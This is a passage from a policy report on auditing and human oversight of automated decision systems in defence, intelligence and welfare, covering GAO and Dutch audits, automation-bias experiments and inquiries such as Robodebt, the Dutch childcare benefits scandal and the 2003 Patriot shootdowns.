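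The council in which the components coordinate this work stopped meeting in late 2024 and did not resume until August 2025. Officials from four components told the auditors that they had problems during that time that collaboration could have helped solve. Bot Mutiny quotes GAO's warning that without a charter the council "is at risk of lapsing again".

Two answers in the survey bear on the double black box. The Marine Corps said that the department's responsible-AI tools were not available in its classified environment, where outsiders can see least. The Air Force said that it could learn too little about the data, algorithms or characteristics of suppliers' proprietary models, so its own staff face some of the opacity that an outside auditor would.

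A change in reporting lines may make the division's work harder. The division belongs to the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025. According to GAO, the CDAO now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering. This official also has to get new technology built, so the division's staff may have to criticise programmes that their own superior wants to advance.

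GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and deal with the shortage of staff. The department agreed to both by email, but GAO still lists both as open and has set no completion date. The department's response to an earlier recommendation gives little reason to expect quick action. When GAO asked it to set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce, the department partly agreed, planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 and said it needed more money. By September 2025 it had sent GAO nothing further. GAO now suggests that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out this and other earlier recommendations.

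The audit mainly examined process, with a few questions about individual systems. It showed that the department had too few people to check its own policy, but it gave no error rate for any system and did not examine any particular strike or surveillance decision.

### The inspector general and the late directive

The DoD Inspector General (2024), the department's internal watchdog, had also examined the CDAO two years earlier. It originally planned to evaluate both the office's policies and the AI products the office buys and develops. The evaluators found the policies so far behind that they dropped the products from the evaluation and said they would consider evaluating them later.

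The deputy secretary had ordered a directive defining the CDAO's role by 1 June 2022. It was still a draft two years after that deadline, as was the plan for carrying out the department's 2023 AI strategy. Officials blamed the amount of coordination needed across the department and a shortage of staff who publish policies. Officials from the CDAO and the department's chief information office said the lack of a policy had caused confusion about who was responsible for what. The audit trail's authority entry also means little if two offices each think the other is in charge.

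The CDAO neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations, but it sent the inspector general a newly approved implementation plan. The inspector general then closed the recommendation about the plan and kept the other open until the CDAO published its directive and an accompanying instruction. The CDAO had published the directive by the time of GAO's 2026 audit. GAO likewise treated one of its own recommendations as met once the CDAO had described a process for reviewing the AI strategy every year. Auditors can close a recommendation just because a document now exists, so neither decision shows whether commanders use AI any better.

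### Buying systems that nobody can inspect

The Air Force complained about opaque models, a problem that a purchase contract could prevent. If the contract gives the government the right to inspect the training data and test the model, its auditors can do so too. Without that right, the supplier can refuse, as the manufacturer did in the case over facial recognition in Cardiff.

In January 2026 GAO reported on how federal agencies buy AI. Officials at four agencies, including the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, said their policies did not require them to collect lessons learned. The agencies were therefore missing chances to reuse good contract terms, such as those on data rights and testing, and to avoid repeating mistakes. For example, one office may discover after signing that it cannot see how a model works, and another may later accept the same terms. This was another process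 audit, so GAO identified a likely cause of poor contracts but did not establish how many contracts lack a right of inspection.

### A cyber-security tool at Homeland Security

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, is the closest real counterpart to the hypothetical cyber-security centre. In February 2024, GAO published an audit of how CISA uses AI to defend networks.

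The auditors began with the department's public inventory of AI uses. Its components had proposed 79 uses for the 2022 list, and the department published 21, two of them for cyber-security. After several interviews, CISA staff told the auditors that one of these two was not AI and that they did not understand how to remove it from the list. It was still there in November 2023. The department's technology office had relied on the components to decide what counted as AI. Inventories can therefore have wrong entries as well as omissions.

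The remaining tool is part of a service CISA uses to exchange information about cyber threats with companies and foreign governments. Contributors sometimes include personal details unrelated to the threat. As decision support, the software flags possible names, email addresses and identification numbers, and an analyst decides whether to remove them. A mistake can expose somebody's private information, but it usually does less harm than disconnecting a hospital.

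GAO assessed CISA against 11 practices from its framework and found that CISA had fully implemented four, implemented five to varying degrees and not implemented two. CISA had consulted widely, written clear specifications and considered the relevant laws. It had not defined the roles of all the offices overseeing the tool. It also had no measure of whether the tool helped to share warnings quickly, although speed was a goal.

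Both missing practices concerned the data used to develop the tool. Nobody could document where the data had come from. Officials thought the data might have included invented names, email addresses and social security numbers, but the people who had worked on the data were no longer available, and CISA kept records for only three years. The officials knew of no assessment of the data's reliability. They considered the data adequate and may be right, but an auditor cannot check this.

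CISA was still using the tool after its development records no longer existed. An agency could avoid this by starting the retention period when it retires a model rather than when it creates one. Even then, three years may be too short for security decisions. Yonas Fikre, for example, sued in 2013 over his placement on the No Fly List, four years after his trip to Sudan.

The audit examined one real system, but it scored how well CISA manages the tool rather than how often the tool misses a name. The Department of Homeland Security agreed with all eight recommendations, which included documenting the test methods and setting a schedule for monitoring. Two years later, GAO still listed all eight as open.

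### Nine Dutch algorithms

In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit, the Dutch counterpart of GAO, assessed nine government algorithms against the same criteria. Government bodies used them in areas such as benefits, policing and passport photographs. The auditors asked who was responsible for each algorithm, how its developers had built the model and chosen the data, and whether it respected privacy. They also checked ordinary IT security, including who had access to the system. Security also matters for an audit trail, because a person with unauthorised access might alter the software or its records.

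Only three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. The other six carried risks ranging from poor control over results to bias and data leaks. The police, the migration directorate and the office for identity data each had several problems. The police used an algorithm to forecast where and when incidents were likely and had not checked it for bias. The other two had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing with the suppliers who was responsible for what.

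Two of the three worst results came from a police force and a migration authority, but nine selected algorithms are too few to show that security bodies generally do worse. The audit shows that an outside auditor can examine a police algorithm in detail and publish the main findings, though the Dutch system supported ordinary policing, where less needs to be kept secret than in counter-intelligence.

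The court followed this up in 2024 with a survey of 70 government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems. The organisations had published only about 5 per cent of the systems in the national algorithm register and had not weighed the risks of more than half of those in use. The survey covered many more systems than the 2022 audit, which examined a few closely, but it relied on what the organisations reported about themselves. An audit office needs both kinds of study, because a survey can help it choose which systems to examine closely next.

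### Searching the secret databases

None of these audits reconstructed an individual decision. Some intelligence overseers can come closer because the law lets them log in to a service's systems, while many legislators are not allowed to ask about a particular operation. In *Data-driven Intelligence Oversight*, Vieth and Wetzling (2019) found that only a minority of European overseers had this access. It lets inspectors arrive unannounced and choose their own searches. An overseer without it usually has to request files, which gives the service some control over what the overseer sees.

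Inspectors can use this access to test a service's filters. If the law forbids a service to keep the calls of a protected group, such as lawyers, and the service says its software deletes them, inspectors can search the database for telephone numbers that should have been removed. Any match shows that the filter failed, without the inspectors needing an explanation of the algorithm. However, the search covers only numbers the inspectors already know, so it may miss a lawyer's new number.

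Vieth and Wetzling also recommend analysing log files, which record who searched for what and when. Unusual patterns can reveal abuse, such as an officer looking up a former partner. Deletion logs can show that a service keeps data for too long, for instance after staff merge two databases with different time limits. With a digital record of warrants, a judge could see how a service is already watching someone before approving another method.

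These methods have to be adapted somewhat when software makes the selection. An officer's improper search stands out because it differs from colleagues' searches, but a faulty program makes the same mistake every time, so its log looks regular. The service may also log only the searches that staff make. Overseers would need the service to log every person the software selects, with the seven kinds of record set out above. They could then pick cases at random, rerun them and ask staff to justify the result.

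Each account that gives overseers direct access creates another way into a secret database, and executives may object that overseers are intruding on their responsibilities or duplicating checks inside the service. Inspectors also need technical skills and money. Germany's federal intelligence services had a budget of about €1.4 billion in 2018, while the secretariat of two of their main oversight bodies had €3 million, or about 0.2 per cent as much. The €3 million excludes several smaller oversight bodies, but Vieth and Wetzling suspect that most European countries spend less than 1 per cent of their intelligence budgets on expanding oversight.

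Their recommendations come from interviews, desk research and a workshop with overseers, not from a comparison of how many violations different methods uncover. They present the tools as additions to traditional inspections. This is sensible because a database search can show that a service selected someone, but inspectors may still have to interview staff to learn why they accepted the selection.

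### AULA: checking authority before an agent acts

A log is useful only after the event, and the weakest part of most logs is their record of authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it, under what legal authority it acted or whether anyone validly granted that authority.

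In November 2026 they proposed the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) to close this gap. A register would tie every AI agent to at least one identified legal person. A "smart legal instrument", a legal document that software can evaluate, would set out what the agent may do. The software would apply this document while the agent was operating, taking account of the law in force at that moment. The proposal covers any system that acts without a person approving each action, including autonomous weapons.

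For armed forces, Blycha and colleagues base the scheme on an accountable officer in the chain of command and a mission plan in the form of a smart legal instrument. Before a drone attacked, a defence body would in effect have to check that the drone was on the register, that the officer's authority was still valid, and that the target, area and time fell within the plan. It would record each result, the officer and the version of the plan. If the officer or a superior withdrew the authority, the next check would fail. Blycha and colleagues call this mechanism a legal kill switch.

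Such records would fill in the authority entry of the audit trail much better than an ordinary access log. Software can easily verify that a drone is inside an area or that an approval has not expired, but verifying that an attack is proportionate is much harder. Either someone has to define proportionality as a number beforehand, or another model has to interpret it during the operation, and that model would need its own audit trail. The brigade commander whose drone swarm finds the tanks scattered would face the same problem again, because a plan written for a formation may not cover single vehicles.

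A register that links every military agent to a named officer would be a valuable target for spies, so an armed force would probably keep it classified, and only outsiders with clearance could then verify that the register was independent. Blycha and colleagues list defence use among the limits of their design and empirical validation among the open questions. Such validation could test what a weapon does when an enemy jams its connection and it cannot confirm that its authority is still valid. If the weapon continues the attack, the officer can no longer withdraw its authority, but if it holds fire, the enemy can stop an attack by jamming the connection.

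## Experiments on human reviewers and on public acceptance

An audit trail can show that an officer had thirty seconds and pressed "approve", but not whether the officer would have noticed a mistake. Researchers test this by giving people wrong advice and counting how often they follow it. The results matter because Canada's rules require a human decision in serious cases, and the EU's top court accepted the screening of air passengers partly because a person reviews every match. In surveys about whether automated decisions are rightful, respondents usually prefer a human to take part, but researchers rarely tell them whether that human would catch an error.

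### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. Reviewers make an error of commission when they act on wrong advice, as when they approve a strike on a vehicle that the software misidentified. They make an error of omission when they overlook a problem because the software did not flag it, as when an analyst never opens a report that a filter discarded. People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that the machine is more reliable than they are.

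It can be hard to tell afterwards whether someone trusted a system too much or too little. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, present the *Vincennes*'s shooting down of the Iranian airliner as algorithm aversion. They write that the Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew overruled it. Crootof writes that Aegis mislabelled it as a fighter. In both versions the crew disregarded accurate data, but in Crootof's the system also misled them. An inquiry would have to establish what was on the screen before recommending more or less trust in the system.

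### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested automation bias on a military task with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. A "team member" then recommended an answer, after which they could change their own. The researchers randomly varied whether this adviser was an algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether its advice was correct. Each participant did five practice rounds and ten real ones, some of them without advice.

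Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the adviser was an algorithm, the probability of switching depended on how much they knew about AI and how often they had used it. It was an estimated 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their knowledge. People who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time after an algorithm's advice, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score.

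These figures count switches after both good and bad advice, so they measure reliance on the algorithm rather than error. On average, participants got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, which is barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to follow advice. In a further analysis that comes closer to measuring error, among people who did badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a wrong answer rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their AI background increased. However, few participants were at the upper end of the scale, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

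### West Point cadets

Horowitz and Kahn assumed that on such a task the public would behave much like military personnel. In May 2025, they and Laura Resnick Samotin of the US Military Academy at West Point tested this assumption by giving the same test to 236 cadets there. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. In the table, "net agreement" is the percentage who agreed with a statement minus the percentage who disagreed.

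| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer when the algorithm was wrong (easier rounds, adjusted for differences between the groups) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Net agreement that AI has many beneficial applications | 87.7 | 72.5 |
| Net agreement that AI is more accurate than humans | −6.9 | 26.6 |

The cadets were more enthusiastic about AI than the public but less inclined to believe that it outperforms people. The public hardly distinguished between a well-tested adviser and one still in testing, but the cadets switched nearly twice as often for the well-tested one, as good reviewers should. Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

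They also report that cadets and the public rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that training may reduce automation bias without reducing aversion. The finding may have a simpler explanation. The public's 1,592 trials almost exactly match the number of easier rounds in which anyone in that group received algorithmic advice, so they probably include rounds in which the participant already agreed with the algorithm and had nothing to change. Otherwise, people would have rejected about nine in ten pieces of good advice, which is hard to believe. For the same reason, the figures of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent probably understate how often people gave up a right answer after receiving wrong advice.

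The cadets' training may explain their better results, but the experiment cannot establish this because the two groups also differed in other ways. West Point selects its students, and the cadets who took part were volunteers from a single course. Members of the public had taken the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for this using five practice rounds, which give only a rough measure of skill.

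Two features of the design probably made reviewers perform better than they would in service. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which is known to reduce over-reliance. The algorithm was also wrong in about half the rounds, whereas an armed force would only field a system that is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. This supports Engin and colleagues' argument that people supervise a machine less well as it improves.

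### Police officers, civil servants and faces

Dutch police officers have tested a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system, which recommends where to patrol. According to *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), the officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. Such officers could correct the system's mistakes when those mistakes look odd to them. But if the software and the officer share a prejudice about a neighbourhood, the officer will miss it. *‘Just like I thought’* also concludes that a fair system may fail to correct a biased officer.

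Three Dutch experiments, also published in 2023, produced a similar pattern outside policing. Participants read a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some believed an algorithm had made the prediction, and others believed a human expert had. Neither the 605 people in the first experiment nor the 904 in the second followed the algorithm more than the expert. In the second experiment, however, participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance from either source if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

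The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither effect. They took part shortly after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in Dutch childcare benefits, which may have made them more careful. The comparison shows only that they did not favour the algorithm over the expert. They could have trusted both too much, so the result does not establish the experimenters' conclusion that there was no automation bias.

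In a simulated police search using facial recognition, participants judged a candidate's face to look more like the culprit's if it came with a high confidence score, although the experimenters had assigned the scores at random. A human check adds little in this situation because the score influences how similar the faces look to the reviewer. However, when people matched faces with the help of a simulated recognition system, those who trusted automation improved more than those who trusted it less.

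Whether trust helps therefore depends on how good the advice is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked data labels presented as AI suggestions. Those who viewed AI favourably corrected fewer of the wrong labels, and participants overall corrected fewer when corrections took extra effort. An interface that lets an officer approve a match with one click but requires a written justification to reject it would encourage officers to leave errors uncorrected.

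Serving staff are hard to recruit for such research. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) studied twelve retired Dutch police officers because serving officers hesitated to take part during the debate about the EU's AI Act. Explanations that combined text and images raised the retired officers' trust in a predictive policing system but did not improve their decisions. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the result agrees with the larger police experiment that explanations do not reliably improve decisions.

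### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, a technology policy scholar at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms (Green, 2021). Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some let officials override it, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green thinks these policies rest on the untested assumption that people can provide the oversight required, and he argues that the evidence suggests they cannot. As a result, the policies make flawed systems look acceptable without correcting them. They give the public a false sense of security, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the operator, who becomes Elish's "moral crumple zone".

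Some of the evidence comes from criminal justice and medicine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a risk score did not make participants' decisions more accurate and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in them. Judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their old habits. Dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system. Because people can follow a machine too closely in one setting and ignore it in another, a rule that only requires a human to be present has unpredictable effects.

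Even a reviewer who catches many mistakes can make matters worse. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 wrong. The reviewer reverses half of these mistakes but also wrongly reverses 2 per cent of the 980 correct decisions, or about 20. There are now 30 wrong decisions instead of 20. In general, if *e* is the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and *w* the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly reverses, review reduces the number of errors only if

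*ec* > (1 − *e*)*w*.

In the example, *w* would have to be below about 1 per cent. The more accurate the system, the harder it is for the reviewer to improve on it.

The formula gives all errors equal weight, but in security work they are seldom equally bad. Wrongly rejecting a planned strike may lose an opportunity, while wrongly approving one may kill a family. Review may then be worthwhile even if it increases the total number of errors. If a cyber-security agent proposes disconnecting a hospital, either mistake can kill people, and the case for a reviewer depends much more on the error rates.

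Green wants to replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce empirical evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review this justification democratically, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval. A security organisation could meet the first requirement in secret, but it would need a substitute for public review, such as a committee with security clearance and the power to reject the algorithm.

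Green's argument is strongest against rules that count any human involvement as a safeguard, and less convincing as a general claim about what people can do. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most work on oversight is either conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks in controlled studies. Weak performance in a twelve-minute online survey does not prove that a trained watch officer would fail. But an agency that wants to rely on the officer should have to provide evidence that the officer can do the task.

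### Whether training, time and authority can make review work

Defenders of human review reply that governments have mostly tried it under bad conditions. They argue that reviewers could catch errors if they knew the system's weaknesses, had time to check its output and could reject it without harming their careers.

The evidence for training is mixed. The cadets' results are encouraging, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that training in decision-making and in AI can reduce automation bias. But Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in an influential 2010 review that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Horowitz and Kahn's curve may explain the disagreement. If people with a little knowledge rely on algorithms most, a one-hour awareness course might make a novice less critical. An agency would do better to let reviewers practise on the actual system, including cases where it fails, and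 to tell them its error rates.

Changing the order of work may help more than teaching people about bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that people rely less on wrong advice if they decide before they see it. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with doing the whole task alone. A border officer could decide first by comparing two photographs and recording a judgement before the software displays its score. No officer could search a million faces alone, but software that does so could still show the officer several candidates in random order and without scores.

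The same research is relevant to proposals to have one AI system check another. *Trusting the Tool* studies whether a language model that searches code for security flaws relies too heavily on the assurances of an analysis program it uses. It tests remedies borrowed from research on people, including making the model commit to an answer first. A cyber-security centre cannot assume that a second machine will review independently.

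Reviewers also need time. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, which allowed less time or hid more of the aircraft, participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch after an algorithm's advice. The difference is modest, but all the rounds were short, and nobody had time to consult another source, as a careful analyst would want to. Green told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that human overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). He was discussing Google's spam protection, but a passenger information unit can have the same problem. An agency can calculate the time available per match by dividing its reviewers' working hours by the number of matches. If they had only forty seconds for each, reviewers could hardly fulfil a legal duty to examine every case individually.

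Experiments have examined authority to refuse less than any other condition. Participants in the aircraft task could reject any recommendation without consequences, whereas a junior officer may have to explain a refusal to the commander who ordered the system's use. Kahn and colleagues accept that an organisation could instruct personnel, through its standard procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The resulting errors would come from the organisation rather than from an individual's bias. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that the size of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface. Reviewers may therefore do better if they expect somebody to ask about the quality of their decisions, as long as a wrong approval counts against them as much as a wrong refusal.

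European law assigns some of these tasks to the wrong party. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that suppliers of high-risk systems must enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, while the organisations that use the systems must choose competent overseers. But those organisations control many causes of the bias, such as motivation and working conditions. A supplier cannot reduce a border guard's caseload, for example. The AI Act exempts purely military systems, so an armed force would have to impose both duties on itself.

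A little evidence comes from actual police work. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) reports that London's Metropolitan Police looked into false matches by its live facial recognition cameras and found that officers had arrested only people on wanted lists. If so, officers caught the software's errors before they led to an arrest. However, the force was examining its own conduct, and a false match can do harm without an arrest, as Shaun Thompson's case shows.

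An agency can measure its reviewers' performance by planting errors. Airport X-ray machines already add fake images of weapons to scans of passengers' bags to test whether screeners notice them. A passenger information unit could plant false matches in its reviewers' daily work, and an armed force could do the same in exercises, where nobody could carry out a strike by mistake. The test needs many planted errors, because a reviewer who catches all of 30 could still be missing up to about 10 per cent of errors, by the calculation auditors use for a sample without mistakes. The test should also include correct matches that look suspicious, because a reviewer could otherwise get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

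Most of these remedies assume that the machine produces one output for a person to accept or reject. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that the usual models of oversight were developed for such systems. An agent that takes two hundred steps to investigate a network may make its decisive mistake at step twelve and still produce a final recommendation that looks sensible. An agency would have to choose beforehand which steps need approval and then plant errors at those steps too.

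### What people consider legitimate

Whether reviewers catch errors is relevant to whether a decision is rightful, but survey experiments measure only whether people see the decision as legitimate. In these experiments, researchers randomly give respondents different descriptions of a decision and compare their ratings.

In an early experiment of this type, 572 people judged three ways of dividing up the European Union's budget: by politicians alone, by an algorithm alone, or by politicians choosing among an algorithm's suggestions. They rated politicians alone highest on input legitimacy, since that arrangement seemed the most open to citizens. They rated the mixed arrangement as highly as politicians alone on throughput and output legitimacy. They tended to see decisions by the algorithm alone as illegitimate. People may want different things from a decision about one person than from a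 budget, which concerns a whole society.

*Algorithmic governance* (2025) tested views of automated decisions about individuals in child protection services among 842 top-level public administrators and a representative sample of 3,245 citizens in Finland. Respondents considered the decisions more legitimate when the algorithm was transparent and when a human had discretion. Both effects were larger among the administrators. They may understand better than most citizens what can go wrong when nobody may depart from a rule, or they may value discretion because it belongs to people like them. The difference between the groups does not show which explanation is right.

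Child protection resembles security work in that the state can coerce people who did not ask for its help, and much of the file is confidential. But the family knows about the decision and can usually see some of the reasons. An intelligence service cannot offer the person it is watching the transparency that raised the Finnish ratings. The experiment does not show whether people would accept transparency towards a committee instead.

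Surveys suggest that opinions on autonomous weapons depend heavily on what respondents hear about the consequences of using them. In an Ipsos poll across 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, published in 2021, about six in ten people opposed lethal autonomous weapons. But in American survey experiments in 2016, Horowitz found that people became much more willing to use such weapons if this would protect American troops, and more supportive of developing them if other countries or armed groups were doing so. The poll is therefore poor evidence of how the public would react in a war, when a government would emphasise these points.

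Kahn and colleagues cite surveys by Paul Lushenko, one of them with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, in which American military respondents trusted AI in theory but were conservative about how it should be used and overseen. These attitudes matter because a commander who thinks a system is illegitimate may refuse to use it. But soldiers' approval would not give the system a democratic mandate, any more than the Finnish administrators' approval would.

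The most transferable finding is probably that people object more to a machine that decides alone than to one that advises a human. It appeared in the budget experiment, and the Finnish results on discretion suggest the same. The size of the effect transfers less well, because respondents judge a short description of a system they will never encounter. Someone who had missed a flight because of a false match, or who was frightened by a recent attack, might judge the same system quite differently.

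Public approval of human involvement also does not show that the human corrects errors. Respondents read that an official has discretion and presumably imagine one who uses it well. An agency could therefore gain public support by adding a reviewer who approves every recommendation, which is the false reassurance that worries Green. Researchers could measure how much approval depends on the reviewer's performance by telling some respondents that reviewers catch nine in ten planted errors and others that they catch one in ten. If both groups approved equally, it would mean that people value the presence of a human for its own sake, and an agency would gain little public support by making the review effective.

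## Inquiries into automated decisions that went wrong

After a real failure, investigators first have to find the error and then work out who could have stopped it, whereas researchers running an experiment know which advice was wrong because they planted it. The fullest records come from welfare offices, where people received letters about the decisions and could complain.

### Robodebt: a year's income spread evenly

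Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and reclaimed benefits that people had supposedly been overpaid. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. When the two did not match, the recipient was asked to explain the difference. If the recipient did not reply or could not find old payslips, the system spread the tax office's total evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

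In a hypothetical case, a shop worker has no job for 13 fortnights and then earns A$2,000 in each of the other 13. The benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, so the worker correctly receives A$500 a fortnight while unemployed. The software averages the A$26,000 on the worker's annual tax record to A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income the benefit would be only 500 − 0.5 × 900 = A$50. The worker owes nothing, but the software reclaims A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights without work, a total of A$5,850.

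More generally, if *b*(*x*) is the benefit due to someone who earns *x* in a fortnight, a person who honestly reports earning *y* in each of *n* fortnights on benefits, and *Y* over the whole year, faces a claim of

*n* × [*b*(*y*) − *b*(*Y*/26)].

This is correctly zero if the person earned the same amount all year. But people who claim unemployment benefit for part of a year usually have uneven earnings, so the method was least reliable for the people it was most often used on. The software did the arithmetic correctly, and a test against its specification would have found no fault.

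Government lawyers advised in 2014, before the Robodebt scheme began, that income averaging did not fit the law. By the end of 2016 the system was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. Tribunal members began to cancel debts based on averages. The department did not appeal, so no higher court ruled on the method, and the department continued to use it for everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, examined why lawyers, the tribunal, the ombudsman and the information commissioner all failed to stop the scheme.

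The Robodebt scheme ended after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019. In 2020 the government settled a class action, cancelled the debts based on averages and apologised, according to an overview by APRA (2024), Australia's banking regulator. *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by the Prime Minister of Australia, says the scheme had more than 500,000 victims and accuses the previous government's ministers of ignoring warnings for almost five years. The Prime Minister was a political rival of those ministers and had promised the inquiry during an election campaign, but the court had already reached the same conclusion about the law.

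According to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023), the royal commission heard 115 witnesses over 46 days and used a sealed chapter to name the people it was referring for possible legal action. In 2024 the public service commission found that twelve current and former officials had breached the code of conduct, but it could not punish those who had left. The inquiries were therefore thorough about causes, but the consequences for individuals were weak.

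### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications by risk. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand without being told why the model had selected them. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

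Much of the damage, however, came from the way officials read the law. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves, and if they could not prove they had paid their full share, the authority reclaimed the entire benefit. A family that had received €10,000 and could not account for €200 might have to repay all of it. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. Fraud investigators also picked out one childminding agency without using the model, and the some 300 families who used that agency became one of the best-known groups affected. A fairer model would have changed which families the authority investigated, but under this reading of the law those families could still have been ruined.

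A lawyer for some of the parents fought the decisions for years, and in 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the tax authority's treatment of them. That year the authority's own legal adviser also warned in a memo that it had acted wrongly, but managers disregarded the warning. Journalists and two persistent members of parliament made the matter public. A parliamentary committee then questioned ministers and officials in public. Its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, concluded that ministers, parliament and the administrative courts shared the blame with the tax authority. The cabinet resigned a month later, though an election was only two months away and the same prime minister led the next government. A second parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that such a scandal could happen again.

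### Canada's visa triage: two accounts of one system

Canada's immigration department uses software to sort temporary visa applications from abroad. No inquiry has found that it failed, but officials and applicants describe the process very differently. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the department's published impact assessment and an outside technical review with 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration.

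The system's documented design is cautious. A decision tree, a model that people can read as a series of questions, sorts applications by complexity and can declare routine applicants eligible, but it cannot refuse anyone. Officers make every refusal and the final decision on each application. They do not see the software's rules or analysis, which is meant to protect them from automation bias. The assessment rates the effect on people's rights as "little to no impact". It also describes bias tests and audit trails, but many of the documents behind these claims are not public.

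Applicants see only a letter or a long wait. One forum post describes a traveller who reported having C$1,500 for a four-hour layover in Canada, but an officer refused him a transit visa for lack of money. Another applicant watched the official processing time rise from about 210 days to more than 390. A pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth and feared that another refusal would harm their future chances. Forum users compare bank balances, passports and waiting times to guess what the department is looking for.

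The posts don't show that the software made a mistake. Officers issue the refusals, and delays may reflect the number of applications. Only about 5 per cent of the posts, some 160, belonged to the groups of discussions about these visas, and Das and colleagues do not treat them as representative. But the comparison shows that the official assessment gives little weight to waiting, which many applicants complain about.

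Nobody will complain if the software wrongly declares them eligible, so the department would have to find such mistakes itself, for instance by having officers reassess a random sample of the automated approvals.

### Patriot: two friendly aircraft in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three aircrew. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reconstructs the Tornado shooting.

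The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on 22 March when the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Its criteria were broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, not just the ones Iraq was known to have. The battery signalled the aircraft to identify itself, but the Tornado's transponder did not respond, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Nobody had loaded the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

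The inquiry lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" as a contributory factor, where "autonomous" means that the battery was working without direct contact with its headquarters. The system formally provided decision support, because the crew launched the missile, but the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The ministry calls the crew fully trained. FlightGlobal, citing a separate American report, says they were newly trained and monitoring up to 50 tracks, and both descriptions may be accurate.

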